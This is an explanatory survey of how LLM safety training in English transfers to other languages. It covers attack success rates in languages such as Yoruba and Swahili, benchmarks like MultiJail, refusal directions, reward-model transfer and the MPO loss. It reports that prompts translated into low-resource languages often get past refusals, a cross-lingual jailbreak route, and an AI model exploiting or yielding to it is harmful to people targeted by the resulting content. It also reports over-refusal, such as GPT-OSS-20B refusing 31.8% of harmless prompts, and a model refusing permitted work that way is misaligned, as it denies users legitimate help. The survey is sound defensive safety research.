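# Transferring safety training from English to other languages: objectives, steering and model merging

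## Why safety training in English falls short in other languages

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text. Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons or abuse, but most of the examples used in this training are in English. A model that refuses a request in English will often answer the same request in Yoruba or Hausa. One remedy is to collect safety examples in every language. Other methods adjust the model so that its behavior in other languages is closer to its behavior in English.

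### How models learn to refuse

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. Most of what a model can do in a language comes from this stage, but some languages have much more text available than others. Researchers classify languages by how much text was available for pretraining, which they call resource level. English and French are high-resource, Thai is usually medium-resource, and Yoruba is low-resource, even though it has tens of millions of native speakers in West Africa.

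A pretrained model continues text and has little tendency to refuse anything. Developers add that tendency in the second stage, alignment training. The simplest technique is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses: the example for a harmful prompt contains a refusal, and each update makes the tokens of that refusal more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works with pairs. For a prompt $x$ the data hold a preferred response $y^+$ (a refusal, say) and a rejected response $y^-$ (harmful help), and the loss is

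$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a copy of the model frozen before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss shrinks as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older technique, also requires a separate reward model. Developers first train the reward model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

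Some methods for transferring safety training to other languages work on the model's internals. An LLM passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Prompts with the same meaning in different languages can have similar or very different hidden states, and researchers can measure the distance between them.

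The anchor language is the one whose safety behavior serves as the reference, and it is nearly always English. A target language is one whose safety behavior is meant to match the anchor's. A held-out language is left out of the safety training and used only for testing. If a team trains a model on English prompts and their Thai translations and then tests it in Yoruba, English is the anchor, Thai the target and Yoruba the held-out language. The safety gap is the difference between a model's rate of safe behavior in the anchor language and its rate in another language.

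### How large the gap is

Studies usually measure safety with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that do not get a safe response. They differ on whether an unintelligible answer counts as a successful attack.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, put the same 572 harmful prompts to three small open-weight models in 14 languages. They translated the prompts from English with Google Translate, translated the answers back, and used WildGuard, an automatic classifier, to decide whether each answer refused or complied. These are the compliance rates for six of the languages, in percent:

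| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Llama complied with about 11 of the 572 prompts in English and about 474 in Yoruba. Gemma, the safest of the three models in English, still complied with more than half of the Yoruba prompts.

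Resource level explains only part of the pattern. Llama complied more often in Japanese (25.0%) than in Thai, although there is far more Japanese text on the web. Meta lists Thai, but not Japanese or Korean, among the eight languages Llama 3.1 supports, so the difference may come from alignment data. Qwen complied more often in Chinese than in English, even though its developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company.

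The Yoruba figures are somewhat noisy. The process involves two machine translations, and a classifier with only two labels may count a garbled answer as compliance. But a gap between high- and low-resource languages remains when irrelevant answers are excluded. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) sorted answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, into harmful, harmless and irrelevant, and computed a harmful rate from the first two groups alone. The rate was 0 to 2% in nine high-resource languages, while in the low-resource languages it ranged from 25% in Halh, a variety of Mongolian, to 38% in Igbo. GPT-4 also gave relevant answers less often in the low-resource languages, in 65 to 82% of cases compared with at least 98% in the high-resource ones.

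Most studies of transfer draw on a few shared datasets:

- MultiJail holds 315 harmful English prompts with human translations into nine languages, from Chinese to Javanese.
- AdvBench-X consists of translations of AdvBench, an English list of harmful instructions.
- XSafety is larger, with 28,000 annotated instances on 14 safety issues in 10 languages, by the count of Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies.
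- PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, serves mainly as training data. It contains pairs of responses to the same prompt, with separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is safer, and can therefore feed DPO directly.

The safety figures that developers publish for large commercial models in system cards (the reports that accompany a release) look far better than those for small open models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported harmless responses to between 99.61% and 99.87% of violating requests in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Korean and Russian, and to 99.11% in English, the lowest rate of the seven. In the same table, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the more familiar order, scoring slightly higher in English (98.60%) than in Korean (97.09%). Languages differed more in over-refusal, the wrongful refusal of harmless requests about sensitive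 topics. Opus 4.6 refused 0.37% of these requests in English, 1.09% in Arabic and 1.06% in Hindi.

These numbers leave the low-resource question open because all seven languages are widely spoken, Anthropic itself describes the test as nearly saturated, and it ran its harder set of prompts only in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, covers the same seven languages but gives only pooled rates, which can't be used to calculate a safety gap between languages. Responses were harmless 94.67% of the time through the programming interface without a system prompt, and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai, where standing safety instructions apply. Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub summaries of the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, in an edition dated October 2, give no safety rates by language. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic began comparing accuracy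 in several low-resource languages with accuracy in English, but this tests capability, and a model that answers competently in a language may not refuse reliably in it.

An outside test suggests that the problem persists in at least one commercial model. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) measured how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused prompts in January 2026. The refusal rate was about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with roughly two million speakers. The evidence is thin, and the exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable. Each language had only 14 prompts, so a single answer moves a rate by seven points. The English prompts were blunt, while the others placed the request within folklore, history or role-play, so language and framing changed together. The scoring looked for stock English refusal phrases, so a refusal in Yoruba could be counted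 as compliance.

### What happened when researchers translated the safety data

The obvious remedy is to translate the training data and align the model in all languages at once. Shen and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta had released the year before. They took HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments about pairs of responses, and translated it by machine so that it covered five high-resource languages, English among them, and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh and Urdu. On the mixture they first ran SFT. They then trained a multilingual reward model and applied RLHF to the model that had come out of SFT. For comparison they tested Meta's own aligned version, Llama-2-chat. The average harmful rates, in percent, were:

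| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before alignment | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| After SFT on translated data | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| After SFT and RLHF on translated data | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama-2-chat | 35.6 | 57.0 |

The two groups were 3 points apart before alignment, 13 points apart after SFT, and 21 points apart in Meta's version. Alignment training widened the gap because it worked much better in some languages than in others, even though the translated data covered all ten languages evenly. Training on one language at a time did no better. SFT in a high-resource language helped only high-resource languages, and SFT in a low-resource language helped neither group.

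RLHF left the model less safe than SFT alone had, partly because the reward model was unreliable in low-resource languages. It picked the better of two responses 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is about chance. In languages such as Igbo and Kamba, the language model was therefore trained on scores that carried almost no information about which response was better.

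Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to pretraining, which includes too little text in these languages for the model to build on. Their direct test of this idea supports it only weakly. They repeated SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text that includes low-resource languages. The harmful rate was 68.2% instead of 70.6% in low-resource languages and 55.0% instead of 57.4% in high-resource ones, so the gap between the two groups stayed the same.

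Poor translation is another possible explanation. The same translation model, NLLB-1.3B, produced the training data, the test prompts and the English versions of the answers. If it translates Kamba badly, alignment in Kamba will look ineffective regardless of pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that translation adds noise to their measurements, and they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation. The harmful rates are also based on few answers, since even Llama-2-chat responded relevantly to only 36.8% of the prompts in low-resource languages. The experiment is best read as evidence of how translated data affected a 2023 model that barely handled these languages.

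### What data for every language costs

Better data would help, but producing it takes a lot of work. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that most alignment methods assume large annotated datasets and a steady supply of human feedback, which most languages lack. CultureGuard, a project to train a safety filter, used 386,000 samples for nine languages, and the team had to generate the samples, filter them and have native speakers check them. SEALSBench, for Southeast Asia, contains 266,000 prompts, also in nine languages.

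Machine translation is the cheap substitute, but the review cites several reports that it damages training data. Standard translation systems corrupt code, formulas and web addresses. When Paul and colleagues filtered translated preference data for Hindi, 40,000 clean examples worked as well as or better than 200,000 unfiltered ones. Tan and colleagues, who built a moderation classifier for Singapore, found that naively translated training data made the classifier worse. Safety data is especially easy to corrupt because its labels depend on intent. If a translator turns a threat into an innocent remark, the example pairs a refusal with a harmless sentence and teaches the model to over-refuse.

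Training a model on refusals copied from a stronger one can make it less safe. When Zhang and colleagues trained open multilingual models on unfiltered refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, jailbreaks succeeded up to 16.6 points more often than before. The review attributes this to the effect of ambiguous half-refusals on the smaller models. Upadhayay and Behzadan found that fine-tuning an aligned model on a new language can weaken its safety even when every example is benign.

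### Using English as the anchor

A model that refuses a request in English already has some internal basis for telling that the request is harmful. The anchored methods try to make that basis count in other languages. Many of them fit one general form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}^{\text{en}}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(q_\theta(x^{\text{en}}),\,q_\theta(x^{t})\big)\right]$$

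The first term is an ordinary safety loss, such as SFT or DPO, on English data. The second is an average over parallel prompts, which express the same request in English ($x^{\text{en}}$) and in a target language ($x^{t}$). $D$ measures how much a quantity $q_\theta$, computed from the model, differs between the two prompts. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the loss penalizes this difference. At $\lambda = 0$, the formula reduces to safety training in English alone.

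Neither term is enough by itself. A model that complies with every harmful request in every language can incur no penalty, so the English behavior has to be kept safe by the first term, or by earlier alignment training if the developer starts from a model that already refuses well. Training can also shrink the distance by moving Yoruba toward English or English toward Yoruba. To move only Yoruba, a designer can treat the English value as a constant when computing the update.

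The choice of $q_\theta$ decides what data the method needs. One option is the margin by which the model prefers a safe response to an unsafe one. Averaged over length, so that long responses do not dominate, this is the reward gap:

$$g_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Zhao and colleagues built their 2025 method MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, on this quantity. To compute it one needs a safe and an unsafe response as well as a prompt.

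A second option is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The distance is then usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When the English distribution comes from the same model, this is a form of self-distillation, in which the model's predictions in English serve as training targets for its predictions in the target language. This provides more information than a single margin because it covers every token, but it requires deciding which English token corresponds to which token in the target language, unless the distributions are compared over the same response.

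A third approach works on hidden states. A consistency loss penalizes differences between the model's representations of parallel prompts, and it needs no responses in the target language. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the Multi-Lingual Consistency loss of Bu and colleagues (2026) acts on the direction of the vectors and aligns several languages in a single update. This approach assumes that prompts with similar internal representations will lead to similar answers.

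Other methods change the weights directly, without a penalty term. Liang and colleagues (2026) identify a small subset of weights that accounts for much of the safety behavior, then compute a correction for low-resource languages with a formula instead of gradient training. Shin and Hwang (2026) take the layers most involved in safety from a model aligned in a high-resource language and transplant them into a model that is good at the target language. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, without changing the weights. This vector is often the refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts.

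All of these methods reduce the need for responses and human judgments in the target language. Those that compare parallel prompts still depend on translation, though a prompt is usually shorter and easier to check than a full set of ranked answers. All of the methods also inherit the flaws of the English anchor. A model that refuses too much in English will learn to refuse too much in other languages, and harms missing from the English safety data stay uncovered. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Inuwa-Dutse's finding that, in Hausa, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

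## What English-only safety training transfers by itself

Safety training on English data alone changes a model's behavior in other languages, because a multilingual model processes all of them with the same weights. This transfer is the baseline for every other method. An added objective is worth using only if it makes a model safer in other languages than English training alone would. How much transfers depends on the behavior. Training against toxic text transfers well to the languages researchers have tested, while training to refuse harmful requests transfers unevenly.

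### Toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to six open models that had gone through pretraining but no safety training. The data were 24,576 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation as the preferred response and a toxic one as the rejected response. The test prompts came from RTP-LX, a collection of about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, some professionally translated from English and some written for a particular language. For each prompt a model produced 25 continuations of 20 tokens, and Google's automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated their toxicity. The table gives the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic, in percent, averaged over 17 languages:

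| Model | Before English DPO | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the team trained only small add-on matrices for them (less than 2% of the weights) but updated every weight in the two small models. Training also made all six models' text somewhat less fluent. BLOOM-7.1B, the only model the team checked for lost ability, scored about the same as before on knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages.

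To find out why English data had this effect, the researchers looked inside mGPT. Each layer of such a model contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state. Leaving out some details, for an input $x$ it computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \phi(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Each neuron $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, which determines which inputs activate it, and a value vector $v_j$, which makes certain next tokens more likely. The function $\phi$ turns the match between the input and the key vector into an activation. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic English comments from mGPT's hidden states, then picked the 100 value vectors whose directions were closest to the classifier's. Of these, 36 belonged to neurons that were active when the model continued the English test prompts.

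These neurons are multilingual in both their inputs and outputs. Prompts in many languages activate the same key vectors, and one value vector promotes words for women and gender in Spanish, German, French, Dutch and Russian. Manually lowering the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 without any training. English DPO also lowered their activations in every language. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, although it comes from one small model.

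The transfer was still uneven. In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Over 200 parallel prompts, the percentage drop in toxicity correlated at $r = 0.73$ with bilingual sentence retrieval accuracy, which measures how often a sentence's hidden state can be used to pick out its English translation from a set of candidates. So English training helped most in languages that the model already represented similarly to English.

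The four languages at the bottom also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, and most of those at the top are closely related to English and share its alphabet. With only 17 languages, the correlation can't separate these causes. The study covers only high- and mid-resource languages because Perspective API does not support others. If the pattern extends to low-resource languages, one like Igbo would benefit much less, but the study did not test this.

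### Reward models trained on English preferences

A developer can also train a reward model on human judgments of English responses, then use it to score responses in another language, such as Turkish. Unlike English-only DPO, this requires running the optimization separately in each target language, but it needs no human judgments in those languages.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested the idea on summarization in six languages and on open-ended dialog in three. They started from models already trained with SFT in the target language and used the reward model either as the training signal for reinforcement learning or to pick the best of 64 sampled responses, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the result to an ordinary response from the SFT model, so 50% means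 the reward model did not improve the responses.

With best-of-64 summaries and Google's PaLM-2-L as the judge, the English reward model reached win rates of 56% in German, 63% in Vietnamese, 66% in Spanish, 67% in Turkish and 71% in Russian. In all five languages it beat the reward model trained on human ratings in that language, by 4 to 7 points. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to favor particular words, which a model can exploit when writing in the same language but mostly can't when writing in another. Their evidence is slight. Word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores for text in the language it was trained on, and 63% for text in other languages.

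In human evaluations, an English reward model applied to Spanish dialog had a win rate of 52% on 100 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The win rate was higher for Spanish summaries, at 66 to 67%. The paper's headline figure, a preference above 70%, comes from a Spanish reward model applied to English dialog, but spreading English training depends on transfer in the opposite direction.

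In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) used newer models and found stronger evidence in favor of training in English. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They then tested on a translated benchmark whether each reward model scored the better of two responses higher. With both 3B base models, the English reward model was on average 3 to 6 points more accurate in each of the four languages than the one trained on that language. Its only large deficit was in ordinary Chinese chat, where it trailed by 11 points with one base model and 14 with the other.

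The researchers then had the reward models label responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained Qwen on those labels with DPO. Labels from the English reward model led to better instruction-following than labels from the target-language models in three languages, and the two tied in Chinese. However, the target-language models were trained on machine translations and the English one on original text, so cleaner data may explain some of the English model's advantage. Wu and colleagues' study avoids this problem because people rated the summaries in each language directly.

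Both studies measure general preference, such as which summary or answer a judge likes better, and neither tests whether the trained model refuses harmful requests. Hong and colleagues come closest, with a benchmark that includes a safety category. In that category, the English reward model was right 83 to 89% of the time and always more accurate than the target-language one. This is far better than the chance-level accuracy that Shen and colleagues found in low-resource languages, but Korean and Chinese, which Hong and colleagues tested, are not low-resource. It is not yet known whether an English reward model can judge refusals in a language like Kamba.

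### Refusal of harmful requests

The most direct test of English-only refusal training is *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026). They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started with 8B and 70B Llama models that complied with most harmful requests because other developers had removed the models' refusal direction, then applied DPO with different mixes of languages. The table gives the average ASR in percent on 1,400 test prompts per language. The last row is Meta's aligned version, for reference.

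| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Meta's aligned version | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

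"Low-resource" here means Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more text available than Yoruba or Igbo.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only alignment does not ensure safety in other languages. After English-only training, the 70B model's ASR was 0.05% in English but 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. English-only training still removed most of the problem, reducing the average ASR over all 12 languages from 67.9% to 5.1%, compared with 0.5% after training on all 12. The 12-language set contained 34,668 examples and the English set 2,889, so the 12-language training may have worked better partly because it used more data. A run with 2,889 examples spread over the 12 languages would have shown whether it did.

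In the 8B model the order was reversed. English-only training gave an average ASR of 2.5%, better than the 3.5% from training on all 12 languages. But after English-only training, the model answered in the prompt's language only a little over two-thirds of the time on average, down from about 91%. It still almost always did so for Spanish and French prompts, but it did so for only 23% of Slovak prompts and 41 to 45% of Czech, Slovenian and German ones. The 70B model nearly always answered in the prompt's language. A plausible explanation is that the 8B model often refused in English, which counts as safe under ASR but is of little use to someone who reads only Slovak. The 70B model had to refuse Slovenian prompts in Slovenian, and it failed more often.

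The paper claims that enforcing replies in the prompt's language can reduce safety in the 8B model. It reports no experiment that enforces the language, so the support is indirect. Part of that support comes from 8B runs that each trained on one language, with the same number of examples. On Slovak prompts, the run trained on Italian answered in Slovak 79% of the time and had an ASR of 25%, while the run trained on French answered in Slovak 8% of the time and had an ASR of 2%. But answering in Slovak more often didn't always come with a higher ASR. The run trained on Lithuanian answered in Slovak only 5% of the time and had a fairly high ASR of 12%, while the run trained on Slovak itself answered in Slovak 48% of the time and had an ASR of 5%. Enforcing the language is probably still a risk when the model has never been trained to refuse in it.

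In the same runs, safety training sometimes transferred well between related languages. Training on either Spanish or Portuguese gave an ASR of about 2% in the other, and training on Polish gave 5.6% in Czech but 19.6% in Latvian. But training on Latvian left an ASR of 18.0% in Lithuanian, the other Baltic language, compared with 3.4% after training on English. English was the best single training language overall, so how closely two languages are related seems to matter less than how well the model knows the training language.

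Models already in use vary as much. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 harmful English requests into templates, translated the templates into up to 60 languages and refilled them with similar content. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of the English originals but to 13.7% of the translated variants. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed at or below 0.5% in both.

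These figures don't isolate the effect of English-only training, since the developers used different and partly undisclosed data, but they show that a small open model can have almost no safety gap on such a test. The small gap may come from undesirable behavior. GPT-OSS-20B also refused 31.8% of the prompts meant to be harmless, which were built from the same templates, though human reviewers thought many of these were not clearly harmless. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that the model nearly always answered harmful requests with the same stock refusal in English, whatever the language of the prompt.

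### Why toxicity transfers more easily than refusal

A model can write less toxic text just by avoiding offensive words. English DPO reduces the activity of a few neurons that promote these words in many languages, and almost anything the model writes instead will count as less toxic, even a dull or incoherent sentence. To refuse a request, the model also has to recognize what the request is for and then switch from answering to declining.

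Harmful requests can be hard to recognize because they may be politely worded. One Lithuanian prompt in RefusEU asks how someone could access a computer system's data without permission. No word in it is offensive, so neurons that respond to slurs and obscenity help little. According to Wang and colleagues, reliable refusal requires a clear separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the model's hidden states, and this separation often gets worse outside English. The problem may be more fundamental in languages with very weak alignment. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), refusal directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts had little or no effect on refusal in any language.

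Some of the contrast also comes from how researchers measure success. Li and colleagues scored 20 tokens at a time, too few to contain most harmful instructions, and tested no low-resource languages, where refusal fails most often. They also counted a fall in Llama 3's toxicity from 64% to 20% as a success, whereas refusal researchers would consider an attack success rate of 20% a serious failure. The two percentages aren't equivalent, because the toxicity measure gives the model 25 chances to fail on each prompt.

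The closest thing to a direct comparison is a side test in which Krasnodębska and colleagues ran their 8B models on RTP-LX. English-only refusal training cut the rate of harmful output in the six lower-resource languages from 15.7% to 0.4%, compared with 2.2% after training on all 12 languages. But English-only training had also worked well for refusal in the 8B model. Refusal failed to transfer to Slovak and Slovenian in the 70B model, for which the paper gives no toxicity results.

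## Preference optimization toward the English safety margin

After English-only safety training, a model's safety in languages such as Slovenian or Swahili depends on how much of that training carries over. Multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO) instead trains the model to match, in each target language, the margin by which the original model prefers a safe response to an unsafe one in English. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to three open models, using 100 English preference pairs and their translations into six languages. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method cut the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.91% to 5.98%.

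### Measuring the margin

The margin is the reward gap (RG), the length-averaged log-probability of a safe response minus that of an unsafe one, written $\text{RG}_\theta(t)$ for language $t$. A gap of 1.58 means that the geometric mean probability of the refusal's tokens is about $e^{1.58} \approx 4.9$ times that of the harmful answer's tokens. At a gap of 0.05 the ratio is only 1.05, so the model barely favors the refusal.

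Zhao and colleagues translated 100 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with Google Translate and measured the average gap in six languages. They also had each model answer the prompts and recorded the ASR in percent:

| Model | Measure | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RG | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| | ASR | 9 | 22 | 15 | 50 | 55 | 57 |
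| Gemma-2-9B | RG | 2.32 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| | ASR | 0 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RG | 1.87 | 1.81 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | ASR | 13 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 69 | 98 |

Within each model, languages with a larger gap almost always have a lower ASR. The few exceptions involve languages with nearly equal gaps, such as English and Chinese in Qwen.

The pattern disappears if the gap is computed the way DPO does, as a difference in total log-probability relative to a reference model. By that measure Llama's gap was 27.02 in English, 29.77 in Swahili and 32.21 in Bengali, so two of its least safe languages had larger gaps than English. One reason is that harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. The reference model may also distort the result. The researchers used the pretrained base model because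 Meta has not released the right reference, the version of Llama from just before preference training.

### How the loss works

MPO starts from a model that already refuses fairly reliably in English. For each of 100 harmful English prompts, the researchers used a refusal written by the model as the preferred response and the dataset's harmful answer as the rejected one. They then machine-translated the prompts and both sets of responses into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, which made 700 pairs including the English originals. MPO therefore used pairs in all six target languages in this experiment, although Lemofouet and colleagues say it does not require them. It avoids only the need for human judgments of responses in those languages.

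The loss has two terms, which MPO simply adds:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\beta\,\text{RG}_\theta(t) - \text{RG}_{\text{ref}}(\text{en})\big)^2\right] \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{en}}) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{en}})\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term compares the gap in a target language with the English gap for the same prompt. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the English gap, which therefore stays constant during training. The second term penalizes changes in $h$, the hidden state at the last token of the English prompt, and is meant to preserve the model's English abilities. The objective has no separate safety loss on English data.

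The gradient of the first term shows what each update does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_1 = 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\beta\,\text{RG}_\theta(t) - \text{RG}_{\text{ref}}(\text{en})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \text{RG}_\theta(t)\right]$$

The expression in parentheses is a weight. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a negative weight makes the gap grow: the refusal becomes more probable relative to the harmful answer. With $\beta = 1$, Llama's average gaps give these values at the start of training, when the English gap is 1.58:

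| Language | RG | Weight | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.60 | −0.98 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | −1.22 | 1.49 |
| Korean | 0.29 | −1.29 | 1.66 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | −1.53 | 2.34 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | −1.54 | 2.37 |

The weight in Swahili is about 1.6 times as large as in Arabic. (In actual training, each prompt has its own English gap and its own weight.) As the Swahili gap grows, the weight shrinks, reaching zero when the gap equals $\text{RG}_{\text{ref}}(\text{en})/\beta$. Past that point the weight is positive and the update makes the gap smaller. The paper's appendix wrongly states that a positive weight leads the model to preserve or even enlarge its gap.

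$\beta$ therefore determines the gap that training aims for in the target language. The researchers used 1.0 for Llama and 1.5 for Gemma and Qwen. At 1.5, the loss is lowest when the gap in the target language is two-thirds of the gap in the anchor. For Gemma, that is a gap of about 1.55, compared with 2.32 in the anchor.

DPO has no such stopping point. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is how much more the model in training favors the preferred response than the frozen copy does. The slope with respect to $m$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which approaches zero as $m$ grows but is always negative, so increasing $m$ always lowers the loss. With noisy translations, this could push a model to keep widening the gap between two garbled responses.

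Like MPO, IPO (an earlier variant of DPO) has a finite target margin, because it minimizes $(m - \tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2$. But IPO uses the same constant for every pair and does not average over length. It did worse than DPO on Llama in the same experiment, so a finite target alone does not explain MPO's results.

### Results on three models

Zhao and colleagues trained each model with MPO, SFT and eight other preference methods on the same 700 pairs, tuning each method's settings. They tested the models on MultiJail, AdvBench-X and CSRT, a set of harmful prompts that each mix up to ten languages. GPT-4o translated the answers into English and labeled them safe, unsafe or irrelevant. Irrelevant answers counted as successful attacks. The table gives the average ASR on MultiJail, in percent, across English and five of the target languages. ORPO, the strongest competitor on Llama and Gemma, combines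 SFT with a preference term and needs no frozen copy of the model.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.91 | 10.95 | 37.62 |
| SFT | 22.28 | 10.11 | 35.24 |
| DPO | 14.65 | 10.64 | 36.03 |
| IPO | 19.10 | 11.06 | 35.72 |
| ORPO | 11.48 | 8.78 | 36.25 |
| MPO | 5.98 | 6.77 | 30.32 |

MPO had the lowest average on all three benchmarks for all three models. It reduced Llama's average from 20.86% to 2.27% on AdvBench-X, where ORPO reached 3.51%, and from 18.10% to 1.59% on CSRT.

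MPO's advantage on Llama was largest in Swahili, where it lowered the MultiJail ASR from 37.78% to 10.79%. ORPO lowered it to 21.27%, and DPO left it almost unchanged at 37.14%. MPO also reduced the rate from 49.52% to 12.38% in Bengali and from 52.38% to 4.76% in Korean. In Arabic, where Llama was already fairly safe, ORPO did slightly better than MPO.

The method helped much less on Qwen. The ASR fell only from 98.10% to 92.38% in Swahili, and it was still 53.65% in Bengali after training. Qwen often gives unrelated answers in these languages, so much of the remaining ASR reflects its poor command of them. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) and *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) both use MPO as a baseline. The latter reran it on the newer Qwen-3-8B, and the Swahili ASR was still 72%.

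General ability changed little. Llama's average score on multilingual MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates open-ended answers from 1 to 10, went from 4.81 to 4.92 in the six target languages. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 45.35% to 44.67%, and accuracy on grade-school math rose from 40.13% to 44.67%. None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal, so a model that learned to refuse every question about drugs or weapons would still do well on them. The omission matters because every prompt in the training data is harmful and every preferred response is a refusal.

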